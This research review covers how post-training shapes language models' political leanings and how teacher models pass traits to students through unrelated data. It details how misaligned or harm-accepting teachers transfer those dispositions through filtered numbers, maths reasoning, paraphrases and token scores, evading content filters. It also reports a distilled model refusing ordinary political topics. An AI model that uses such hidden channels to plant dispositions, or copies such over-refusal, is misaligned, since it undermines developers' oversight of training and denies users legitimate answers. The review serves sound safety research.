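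Rager and colleagues tested the largest distilled model, which DeepSeek built from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, using a program that searches for topics a model refuses to discuss. The distilled model refused topics including Taiwan, protests and the Chinese political system, all of which the original Llama model would discuss. The search doesn't show where a refusal came from, but R1's answers are the most likely source.

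This is hard to reconcile with Naseh and colleagues' finding that the same distilled model avoided only 0.15% of their prompts. The search program marks a topic as refused when at least half of the requests about it fail, so it doesn't measure how often users would meet a refusal. But topics that fail half the time should still have produced more refusals among 10,030 sensitive prompts. The teams may have run the model with different settings. In Rager and colleagues' tests, nearly every refusal came without any reasoning, a pattern Naseh and colleagues never saw in this model.

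Settings can matter this much. Perplexity, an AI search company, fine-tuned a version of the 70B model to answer politically sensitive questions, but this hid the model's avoidance without fully removing it. Rager and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model refused none of ten groups of topics at full precision, but refused all ten after compression to 8-bit numbers, which makes a model cheaper to run.

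## Do the political opinions of annotators and teachers transfer?

A model that answers political questions may lean to one side. It could have picked up the leaning from a teacher model, or from the people who wrote or judged its training answers, if their politics affected those answers.

Companies publish little about who their annotators are. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that about half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi and most were between 25 and 34, while Anthropic's were largely white. These figures are second-hand and don't cover political views. OpenAI selected annotators who tended to agree with each other, and they did so 76% of the time. Anthropic selected people who wrote well, and they agreed 63% of the time. Some newer pools are much more varied. PRISM, a 2024 dataset, contains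 8,100 prompts on value-laden topics from people in 75 countries.

### Does an annotator's politics change the judgement?

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate how offensive and how racist 15 online posts were, then asked them about their beliefs. Five of the posts were anti-Black. The table shows the correlation, from −1 to 1, between the annotators' beliefs and their ratings of those five posts.

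| Annotator's view | Rated offensive | Rated racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |

Conservatives gave these posts lower ratings. Political leaning alone accounts for about 19% of the variation in annotators' ratings of how racist the posts were (0.44 squared), and beliefs about race account for more. An annotator's race mattered less. Black annotators rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white annotators rated them 3.59, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how racist they found them. Conservatives gave higher ratings than liberals to posts in African American English, so they weren't simply more lenient.

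The effects were weaker in a second study that resembled ordinary data collection, with 173 annotators, 571 posts and six ratings per post. Annotators with more racist beliefs still rated anti-Black posts as less racist, but political leaning no longer had a clear effect. The first study used a few hand-picked posts, so its correlations probably overstate how much politics affects a typical dataset.

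A pool's demographics are also a poor guide to its opinions. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (*Beyond Demographics*, 2025) trained Llama 3 8B to predict how annotators rate text for qualities such as offensiveness and politeness, using 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. Giving the model an annotator's age, gender, race and education helped a little. Giving it an ID number, which let it learn each person's habits, helped much more. For annotators it hadn't seen in training, the demographic details were almost useless. The model didn't receive anyone's political beliefs, so this doesn't conflict with what Sap and colleagues found. But a developer who balances a pool by age and race can't assume that its opinions are balanced too.

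### What are annotators for?

Whether an annotator's politics should reach the model depends on why the developer asked for the annotator's judgement. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three accounts of the annotator's role. Under extension, annotators apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. Under evidence, they help the designers learn facts or what a community thinks. Under authority, they decide how the model should behave, as representatives of the public.

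| | Extension | Evidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to hire | People who judge as the designers would | Experts for facts, a cross-section for community views | A random or representative sample |
| How to check their work | Compare it with the designers' own answers | For facts, see whether annotators agree | Agreement is no test |
| If the designers disagree | They can overrule the annotators | They should treat the judgement as evidence | They have a reason to comply anyway |

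Whether this transfer of opinion is a fault therefore depends on the annotators' role. If they are there to extend the designers' views, their own politics contaminate the data, but if they have authority, a model that doesn't reflect their politics is defective. Selecting annotators who agree with each other, as OpenAI did, makes sense when they are extending the designers' views or judging questions of fact. It makes little sense for the other purposes, because it removes the disagreement the developer is supposed to collect.

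Authority is the hardest account to satisfy. Coyne argues that a lone annotator has no authority, and that a group has it only if it represents the population and the designers have agreed to be bound by it. It's hard to see how a teacher model could represent the population, so a developer who uses one to write reference answers is presumably relying on extension or evidence. But on a contested question such as the minimum wage, a teacher's opinion is neither the designers' view nor good evidence of the public's.

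Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing an account for each. In the minimum-wage example, economists could check the claims about jobs, and a representative sample could judge whether the model should recommend a policy. A single reference answer combines both judgments, and a reward for closeness to that answer can't separate them.

### Whose opinions do models resemble?

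Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, made the first large comparison between models and the public. Their dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. They read off the probability that each of nine models gave to every option and compared it with the share of people who chose that option:

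alignment = average over questions of 1 − WD / (N − 1)

N is the number of options. WD, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the group's. If everyone in a group picks the first of four options, a model that always picks the second is one step away and scores 0.67, while one that always picks the fourth scores 0.

The table compares davinci, an OpenAI model with no post-training, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback.

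| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The feedback-trained model matched every group's opinions less well, but the match with liberals fell least. It also tended to give one group's dominant view as if nobody disagreed, and its answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Santurkar and colleagues found that the opinions of feedback-trained models also moved towards those of educated and wealthy people. Models that were liberal overall still gave conservative answers about religion.

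None of this shows that annotators passed on their own politics. OpinionQA contains only American respondents, so it can't show whether OpenAI's models came to resemble annotators from the Philippines or Bangladesh. The two models may also differ in their training data and in the instructions OpenAI gave its annotators. Some of the mismatch may come from the text used to train models before annotators are involved. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues suspect this in *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) because four Qwen and Llama models all diverged from the same demographic groups when rating harmful posts.

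### When does a model acquire its stance?

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tested models repeatedly during training to separate its stages. They took 550 questions from PRISM on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers most, and quickly. Training a 3B Llama model on WildChat, a set of real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all in the first 9% of training. When the same model was trained instead on Alpaca, a set of synthetic tasks and answers, its neutral answers hardly increased, while its supportive answers rose by 15 points. These changes matched the training data. GPT-4o classified 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples as neutral and 67% of the Alpaca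 examples as supportive.

Neither dataset's creators were trying to teach political views, so reference answers can evidently set a model's stance by accident. But the two datasets differ in their prompts as well as their authors, and a supportive answer isn't always political. Bhatia and colleagues note that synthetic datasets tend to be overly agreeable, and a model that learned to agree with whatever it is asked about would look supportive on many topics.

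After fine-tuning, the researchers trained the models on two standard sets of preference data, in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. They describe the changes as minimal, but some seem too large for that description. SimPO, a relative of DPO, raised support by 18 points on immigration and 27 on climate change, which is more than Alpaca's 15. Still, it is fair to say that the models mostly kept the neutral stance they learned from WildChat.

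One reason is that the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same political side and differed in things like length and tone, so an annotator's politics usually couldn't affect the choice. This limits what the findings on toxicity ratings imply for chatbots, because people who compare answers have few chances to express a political view, while the people or models that write the answers can express one in every answer on a political topic.

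To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had a Qwen model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supporting answer was always preferred, DPO raised the 3B Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15. PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores answers with a reward model, didn't change it. PPO's KL penalty kept the model near its fine-tuned stance, and weakening the penalty allowed larger changes.

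### How a narrow majority grows

Reference answers rarely come from people who all agree. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what a model learns from a mixture of views. They used OpinionQA questions on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans (200 questions), college graduates and people with a high-school education or less (156), and evangelical Protestants and everyone else (104).

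They reworded half of the questions (the "covered" questions) 25 times each, with a language model's help, and trained only on the rewordings. They used the other half (the "uncovered" questions) to test whether a leaning would spread. In each corpus, a fixed share of the examples had the first group's most common answer and the rest had the second group's. That share ranged from 0% to 100% across corpora, in steps of ten percentage points.

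Three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B) then went through five training paths. All began with supervised fine-tuning, and four continued with DPO, GRPO or both. The stages before the last used a balanced corpus, so that only the last one introduced a slant. The agreement score is

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives the first and the second group's answer. The amplification score is the number of points by which agreement is further from an even split than the corpus was, in the same direction.

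For example, Llama had an agreement score of 0.72 after fine-tuning on a corpus that was 60% Democratic. It gave the Democratic answer on 72% of the questions where it matched either party, so it amplified the corpus's Democratic majority by 12 points. With a corpus that was 40% Democratic, the score was 0.26, so it amplified the Republican majority by 14 points.

The next table averages amplification over the three models, three pairs of groups and eight corpora that mixed both groups in unequal shares. A model that always gave the majority group's opinion would score 25, because its amplification would range from 10 points in a corpus split 90 to 10 to 40 points in one split 60 to 40.

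| Training path | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

Every path amplified the majority on covered questions, and the paths ending in GRPO did so least. Only one of the 45 combinations of model, path and groups reduced the majority instead (Qwen on education, with DPO last). On uncovered questions, the models leaned the same way as the corpus, but less strongly. Llama's agreement scores on party questions were 19 points from an even split on average, compared with 36 on covered questions. So training on opinions about some issues affects answers on others.

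The way Liu and colleagues scored the answers explains much of the amplification after plain fine-tuning. They counted only each model's most probable option, whereas fine-tuning fits a model's probabilities to the mixture of answers in its data. If 60% of the answers to every question were Democratic, a model that copied the mixture perfectly would give the Democratic answer a probability of 60%, yet it would count as Democratic every time. When the researchers used the full probabilities instead, amplification fell on all five paths, and it fell most for fine-tuning alone. The higher figure still matters in practice, because a chatbot set to give its most probable answer would show users the amplified opinions.

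Amplification largely disappeared when the models learned to reason before answering. They still took on a leaning, but it was usually no stronger than the corpus's, and agreement scores stayed close to the share in the corpus. For fine-tuning and DPO, however, GPT-5.4 had written each piece of reasoning to justify an answer it was given, rather than deliberating freely. Reasoning also doesn't make models even-handed in general. In the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the three models, it increased the average distance from an even split on uncovered questions from 14 points to 21.

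Adding five times as many general-knowledge questions as opinion questions reduced the amplification only slightly, and starting from instruction-tuned models didn't remove it.

But reversing the order of the answer options usually reversed the effect, so a model trained on mostly Democratic answers moved towards Republican ones. The models had probably learned which number to give for each question and kept giving it after a different answer had moved to that number. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect, slightly after fine-tuning alone and much more on the other paths. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how training handles conflicting references than about whether a model acquires a political outlook.

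### Why GRPO stopped short of the majority

In the GRPO stage, copies of the same model were rewarded for matching different groups' answers, and their politics were then compared. This is close to the experiment that is missing for longer answers. Each time a prompt came up, a program drew one reference answer, from the first group with a probability equal to that group's share and otherwise from the second. It then scored eight answers from the model against that reference. An answer that chose a different option from the reference scored 0, and one that chose the same option scored 0.7 plus up to 0.3 for similar wording. There was no KL penalty.

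This reward should push a model to always give the majority's answer, for the same reason that an author's occasional refusals would become constant in the model. A model trained on a corpus that is 60% Democratic should therefore give the Democratic answer to every question the corpus covers. But after fine-tuning and GRPO on this mixture, Llama's agreement score was only 0.70.

That reasoning assumes that the model keeps producing both answers. GRPO learns from differences within a group, so if all eight answers are the same, they earn equal rewards and the model learns nothing from them, even when they all differ from the reference. A model that picks one option 60% of the time and the other 40% gives eight identical answers in under 2% of groups, compared with 92% for a model that picks one option 99% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, which fits their finding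 that the path with DPO just before GRPO amplified least, since DPO left the models very confident even after training on a balanced corpus.

Suppose the earlier stages have fixed the model's answers on half of the questions, split evenly between the parties, and GRPO moves the other half to the majority's answer. The model then agrees with Democrats on 75% of questions whenever the corpus has a Democratic majority. Amplification is 15 points when that majority is 60% and −15 when it is 90%, and it averages zero over all the mixtures. Llama's results on the party questions were similar. On the path ending in DPO and then GRPO, amplification averaged 0.2 points, and agreement with Democrats was 74% when the corpus was 80% Democratic and 22% when it was 30% Democratic. A low amplification score therefore doesn't show that a model's answers reflect both groups' views, because the model could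 still answer every question with complete confidence in one side.

The GRPO runs may also have been too short, or used too low a learning rate, to reach the majority. They made three passes over the data at one fortieth of the fine-tuning learning rate. But DPO used the same learning rate and number of passes, and it amplified far more.

With long answers and a reward such as BLEU, eight responses would almost never earn exactly the same score, so training wouldn't stall in this way. But if all eight took the same side, the differences in reward would come from wording and detail, and the model still couldn't learn to change sides. A closeness reward may therefore keep changing a confident model's style but have little effect on its politics, whoever wrote the references.

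### Can further training remove a slant?

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned eleven copies of Llama on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers, producing agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99. They then trained each copy again on every mixture to see which mixture would bring it back to an even split.

A second round of fine-tuning, on a corpus that was between 40% and 60% Democratic, brought all 11 Llama copies back to an even split. DPO on a balanced corpus left the copies close to where they had started, and the most slanted ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers. The path that ended in DPO and then GRPO was the least reliable. Four of the 11 Llama copies, 5 Qwen copies and 8 OLMo copies did not return to an even split with any mixture in the last stage. One would expect this if GRPO can't change an answer that the model never varies. But the DPO stage on this path had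 also used the slanted mixture, so there was more slant to remove.

Fine-tuning strongly amplified the majority view, but its effect was easy to reverse. DPO followed by GRPO amplified the majority view little and preserved the model's existing views. A developer who starts with a slanted model would do better to fine-tune it on balanced answers than to train it with a balanced reward.

A political slant can return after training has reversed it. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on just 40 examples of the opposing party's answers and counted how many of the models' answers to other questions switched sides. Among models with three training stages, those that had leaned Democratic from the start switched 28% of their Democratic answers, while those that had first leaned Republican and were later trained to lean Democratic switched 83%. With two stages, the difference was much smaller (26%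 against 37%). A test of a model's current opinions can't distinguish an original slant from a reversed one, so a developer who plans to fine-tune someone else's model also needs to know how it was trained.

### Opinions from arithmetic answers

The training answers described so far stated opinions openly. Liu and colleagues also tested whether a student can pick up a leaning from answers on neutral subjects. For each pair of groups and each training path, they chose two of their Llama models with opposite leanings as teachers. The teachers answered 5,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: WinoGrande (choosing which of two nouns fits a sentence), MMLU (exam questions), and GSM8K (school arithmetic problems). Smaller models then trained on these answers, with no opinion questions in the data.

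The table shows the gap in agreement score, in percentage points, between students of opposite teachers. The first row gives the gap between the teachers themselves.

| Model | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers (Llama-3.1-8B) | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The average gap was in the teachers' direction for every student, every benchmark and all three pairs of groups. Students of the more Democratic teacher gave slightly more Democratic answers, and the same held for education and religion. The effect was small. On covered questions, the students took on between 2% and 9% of the difference between their teachers, compared with the 32% and 61% that König and colleagues measured for lost refusals. A gap of 3.6 points is about four answers in a hundred. When Liu and colleagues repeated the opinion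 training of their larger models with different random seeds, agreement scores typically varied by 1 to 8 points, so a single pair of students would prove little, and the evidence for transfer is that the direction was consistent across many pairs.

Students could also appear to adopt a teacher's leanings by copying how often it chooses each option number. Training on opinions had changed how often the teachers answered "1" on WinoGrande, with a gap of up to 65 percentage points between two teachers with opposite religious leanings. Evangelicals' most common answer had the higher number on 67% of the covered religion questions, so a student that only learned to avoid "1" would look more evangelical in a numbered survey. This can't explain all of the transfer, because the leanings also passed through MMLU, where the options have letters and the teachers chose each one about equally often,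 and through GSM8K, where the teachers wrote out solutions.

But numbering could still distort the measurement. Before any post-training, the three larger base models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the survey questions, so Liu and colleagues didn't treat those answers as opinions. The students were also base models, and they wouldn't have learned how to answer a survey from arithmetic problems. If they also favored the first option, a slight change in how often they chose it could look like a change in their politics. Retesting the students with the options in reverse order would help show whether this happened.

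## Can values transfer through answers that do not express them?

The political leanings that passed through arithmetic answers were a weak case of subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's disposition from training data with no visible connection to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues named the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published their results in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. If the effect extends to reference answers in general, a developer could delete everything objectionable from the answers and still train a model towards the values of whoever wrote them.

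### Learning to love owls from numbers

In their main experiment, Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only outputs that were numbers in a strict format, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. When asked, the copy named owls as its favourite animal much more often than it had before fine-tuning. The same happened with other animals and with trees, and when the first model wrote code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers.

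Harmful dispositions passed in the same way. A misaligned teacher, which gave harmful answers on a wide range of subjects, wrote out reasoning for maths problems, and the team kept only reasoning that was correct and free of anything misaligned. The student trained on this reasoning became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers didn't. Misalignment also passed through lists of numbers, even after the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

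To rule out an effect of number training itself, the team trained other students on numbers from the original model, which had not been instructed to love owls. They also looked for overlooked references to the trait by reading the data and by asking language models to search it, and found none. The best evidence against a disguised reference is that numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed the preferences of GPT-4.1 nano but not those of Qwen2.5, which should have been able to understand a coded mention of owls just as well. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same saved version.

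The size of the effect varies a lot between models. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment with five open models. Training on a biased teacher's numbers raised Qwen2.5-7B's probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal by 9.1 percentage points on average. It raised Llama-3-8B's by only 0.8 points and slightly lowered the smallest Qwen model's.

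Most reference answers are prose, and prose can also transfer values it does not express. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and then to paraphrase texts faithfully. Training on the paraphrases raised student models' preference for the animal by up to 19 points. The preference transferred even when the texts expressed dislike of the animal.

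### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues prove that if a teacher and a student start from identical weights (the numbers that training adjusts), one sufficiently small training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, can't move the student away from the teacher.

The argument is short when the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + d the teacher's weights after a little training. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, on the inputs the student will see. To a first approximation, the teacher's outputs on those inputs have changed by Jd. With learning rate η, the student's first step is

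s = η JᵀJd

and its inner product with the teacher's change is

s · d = η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

Because a squared length is never negative, the student's step can't point the opposite way from the teacher's. It can be at right angles to the teacher's step if the teacher's training left its outputs on these inputs unchanged. If the teacher took a small gradient step to improve at something, such as saying it loves owls, the student's step will typically improve the student at the same thing. The calculation applies whether or not the inputs concern owls.

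An invented model with two weights, u and v, illustrates this. Both weights start at 0. The model's liking for owls is u, and its preference for the number 7 is u + v. Owl training raises the teacher's u to 1, so its preference for 7 also rises to 1. A student that copies this preference raises both weights equally and ends with u = v = 0.5, so it acquires half the teacher's liking for owls from numbers alone. A student from another family, whose preference for 7 is v − u, copies the same numbers by raising v to 0.5 and lowering u to −0.5, so it ends up disliking owls. When the two models have different derivatives, the product is no longer a squared length and can have either sign.

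Real fine-tuning doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions, because it takes many steps and the student sees sampled and filtered text instead of the teacher's exact outputs. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as applying only to models near their shared starting point. As the teacher moves further from that point, its outputs give a clearer signal at first, but the student may recover a smaller fraction of the teacher's change. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) adds that the pull towards the teacher weakens when the student copies only a few outputs.

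Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the mechanism still works over many training steps. They gave a small network for recognising handwritten digits three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student, which had the same starting weights, trained only to match the three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student still recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with about 10% by chance.

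At 78% of the training steps, copying the extra outputs also pushed the student towards recognising digits. The average push was tiny, with a cosine of 0.0075 between the two directions (1 means identical directions and 0 unrelated ones), but such weak pushes can add up over training. When Kitkana and Arora removed the push from each step, digit accuracy fell to 10%, although the student copied the extra outputs as well as before.

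### What carries the trait?

The theorem doesn't identify what in the data carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes an early proposal that some numbers and animal names are entangled, so that making one more probable makes the other more probable too. Schrodi and co-authors then found that transfer continued without the entangled tokens. They traced it to divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens after the same text. When they excluded these positions from training on numbers, most of the transfer disappeared.

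Blank and colleagues explain what changes inside the student. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that shifts its behaviour when added. They calculated the teacher's vector as

v = average of [h(trait instruction + prompt) − h(neutral instruction + prompt)]

where h is the model's internal activity. As the student trained on the teacher's numbers, its own activity shifted in nearly the same direction. Undoing this shift removed over half of the acquired preference, and removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer.

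This explanation also predicts which traits will transfer. Adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs to Qwen2.5-7B never made it favor that animal, and none of these preferences transferred through numbers. Models from different families represent the same idea with different directions, which would explain why traits don't transfer to Qwen through numbers written by GPT.

The evidence conflicts on how general the account is. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that students imitate a steering vector if researchers steered the teacher with it, but not if they gave the teacher an instruction instead. Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning only when they trained low-rank adapters (LoRA, small matrices added to the model) and used an optimiser that scales each weight's updates separately. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) makes a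 similar claim in its title. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect in a small model by training all its weights with the simplest optimiser, so neither condition is strictly necessary.

Aden-Ali and co-authors propose a broader mechanism called log-linearity, in which the logarithm of an answer's probability is roughly a linear function of some internal description of the model's instructions. Many examples that each slightly favor an instruction could then together have the same effect as the instruction itself. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes how they exploit this by selecting the examples in existing preference data that agree best with a teacher instructed to have a trait, without asking the teacher to write anything.

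The three accounts are compatible because they cover different questions: where the signal lies in the text (divergence tokens), what the student learns from it (steering vectors), and why answers on other subjects can contain it (log-linearity). Log-linearity has the most uncomfortable implication for reference answers, because if a developer uses a model to choose the best of many human-written answers, the chosen set could carry the model's disposition even though people wrote every word.

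### A safety disposition in correct science answers

Most of these experiments used strange data or trivial preferences. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) tested whether ordinary, correct answers can transfer how a model weighs harm against other goals, including to students with different base models.

Two versions of Qwen3-32B were trained on the same 22 unfinished sentences, but with opposite endings. For example, when a change carries a 2% chance of injury, one version learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, and the other learned to treat 2% as low enough to proceed. Both were then tested on ManagerBench, where a model running an operation must choose between its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The original model avoided the harm in 50.6% of scenarios, the harm-avoiding version in 56.3% and the harm-accepting version in 24.9%. Neither version changed significantly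 in ability or in how often it complied with harmful requests.

All three then answered science and technology questions. Tang and Yen kept 6,943 questions that every version, including a control version with no safety training, had answered correctly at least once. For each question, they took one correct answer from each teacher. They fine-tuned copies of each student, each copy on one teacher's answers. They repeated the experiment with versions of Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as teachers. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each student avoided harm.

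| Teacher family | Student | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% | 27.7 |
| Qwen | Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 18.9% | 25.1% | 34.2% | 15.2 |
| Qwen | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% | 23.5 |
| Mistral | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 30.8% | 26.6% | 44.3% | 13.6 |
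| Mistral | Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 10.4% | 11.3% | 16.4% | 6.0 |
| Mistral | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 30.3% | 31.0% | 30.7% | 0.3 |

With Qwen teachers, the gap between students was about half to nine tenths of the 31-point gap between the teachers. That is far more than the 2–9% of a political leaning that passed through task answers. The two largest gaps somewhat overstate the effect, though. Tang and Yen trained the Qwen2.5 and Granite students three times, and the other runs gave smaller gaps of 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5 and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite. But the harm-avoiding teacher's student avoided more harm in every run.

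The Mistral teachers differed from each other almost as much (27 points) but passed on much less, and nothing measurable to Granite. Ministral shifted by only 6 points, even though it comes from the same company as the teachers. Tang and Yen didn't isolate the reason for the weaker transfer.

Ministral avoided more harm after training on the harm-accepting Qwen teacher's answers than before. A developer who compared the model only before and after training would conclude that this teacher had made it safer, although the other two teachers' answers increased its harm avoidance more.

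The students inherited a particular way of weighing harm rather than general caution. Their compliance with openly harmful requests did not vary consistently with the teacher. Students of the harm-avoiding Qwen teacher also became more reluctant to accept property damage when nobody was in danger. In simulated tasks with tools, the harm-accepting teacher's students chose a harmful tool more often than the harm-avoiding teacher's students did, but with Qwen2.5 this was mostly because they used tools more often overall.

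### Two per cent of the words

To find what carried the disposition, Tang and Yen compared the two Qwen teachers' top-ranked next tokens at every position in the answers. The tokens differed at only about 2% of positions, and were usually ordinary words and punctuation. The team then trained new students, preventing some from learning from these positions and others from learning from the same number of randomly chosen positions.

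| Positions left out | Gap, Qwen2.5-7B | Gap, Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 23.5 |
| Random | 27.1 | 26.1 |
| Divergence tokens | 19.6 | 9.5 |

The Granite result is convincing, since its gap of 9.5 points is well below the gap in any of its three ordinary runs. The Qwen2.5 result is weaker, because an ordinary run with a different random seed produced a gap of 18.7 points with nothing left out. Both students kept much of the disposition, whereas in the number experiments leaving out these tokens had stopped most of the transfer.

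The words that most strongly distinguished the harm-accepting teacher include "spread", "how" and "round", and those for the harm-avoiding teacher include "hold", "outcome" and "alone". Each word occurs in the sentence endings its teacher had trained on. The harm-accepting teacher, for instance, had learned to round a risk down. Some of the hidden signal may be vocabulary left over from that training, which a student from any family could pick up. It is much less clear why writing "spread" more often in physics answers would make a model accept injuries.

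Paraphrasing the answers didn't remove the effect. Tang and Yen had each untrained student paraphrase all three Qwen teachers' answers, then trained students on the paraphrases. In every combination of paraphraser and student, the harm-avoiding teacher's student still avoided more harm. The gap ranged from under 4 points, when Ministral was both paraphraser and student, to over 26, when Granite paraphrased and Qwen2.5 was the student. After Qwen2.5 paraphrased the answers, about two thirds of the words from divergence positions were still points of disagreement between the teachers.

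The choice of rewriter also affected the trained model's values. Qwen2.5 avoided harm 14.5 points less often than before training when it trained on the original teacher's answers as reworded by Ministral, but 18.6 points more often when Granite reworded the same answers. That 33-point difference between rewriters is larger than any gap between the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers. Developers who use a model to tidy up human-written references may also be changing the values that the trained model learns from them.

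### When the teacher only gives scores

The closest evidence on rewards comes from on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher scores their tokens. Tang and Yen gave Qwen2.5 and Granite the same 6,943 questions and had one of the three Qwen teachers score the students' answers. Granite splits text into tokens differently from its teacher, so Tang and Yen compared the probabilities that Granite and the teacher gave to matching stretches of text.

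| Teacher giving the scores | Harm avoided, Qwen2.5-7B | Harm avoided, Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-accepting | 28.4% | 33.4% |
| Original | 35.5% | 39.5% |
| Harm-avoiding | 35.8% | 42.5% |

Scores alone were therefore enough to pass on the disposition. The difference between the two opposed teachers' effects was significant for both students in all three runs. For Qwen2.5, it came almost entirely from the harm-accepting teacher, while the harm-avoiding one had about the same effect as the original. The gaps of 7 and 9 points are smaller than those from fine-tuning on the teachers' text, but the two methods differed in learning rate and amount of training, so the comparison is weak evidence of which is stronger.

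Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, compared the methods more carefully. To make the teachers, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on bad medical or sports advice, or bad critiques, until it gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time. The student was the original Llama, which gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time. The student's training prompts were harmless, and for the two methods that use the teacher's text, they used Gemini to remove any answers that seemed misaligned. The table shows how often the student gave misaligned answers after training, averaged over four teachers.

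| Training method | General prompts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Logit distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

On general prompts, training on scores transferred more of the misalignment than training on text did. Filtering out any misaligned answers the student wrote during on-policy training made no difference, so the teacher wasn't simply reinforcing the student's own occasional bad advice. The maths results are a better test of hidden transfer, because general prompts also ask for advice, and Gemini could miss advice that is only slightly bad. With maths prompts, the student closed only about a quarter to a third of the gap with its teacher, although it trained on many more examples.

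Askin and colleagues also separated the author of the answers from the model that scored them. In one test, a misaligned teacher supplied token probabilities for correct maths solutions that it hadn't written, and the students still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time. Another test used two Qwen3-14B teachers, one misaligned on medical tutoring and the other on sports summaries. Each teacher scored its own answers and the other's. Students of the medical teacher gave misaligned answers about 52% of the time on average, whichever model had written the text. Students of the sports teacher did so 13–16% of the time. In this kind of training, the model that scores the answers matters much more than the model that wrote them.

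With a closeness reward, as in on-policy distillation, the student learns from scores on its own answers, but the scores contain much less information about the teacher. In on-policy distillation, a teacher with the disposition scores every token in the context the student created. A reward such as BLEU gives the whole answer a single number, which depends almost entirely on words that a harm-accepting and a harm-avoiding author would both choose. The few words on which they would differ belong to a particular sentence in the reference, and the student has usually written a different sentence.

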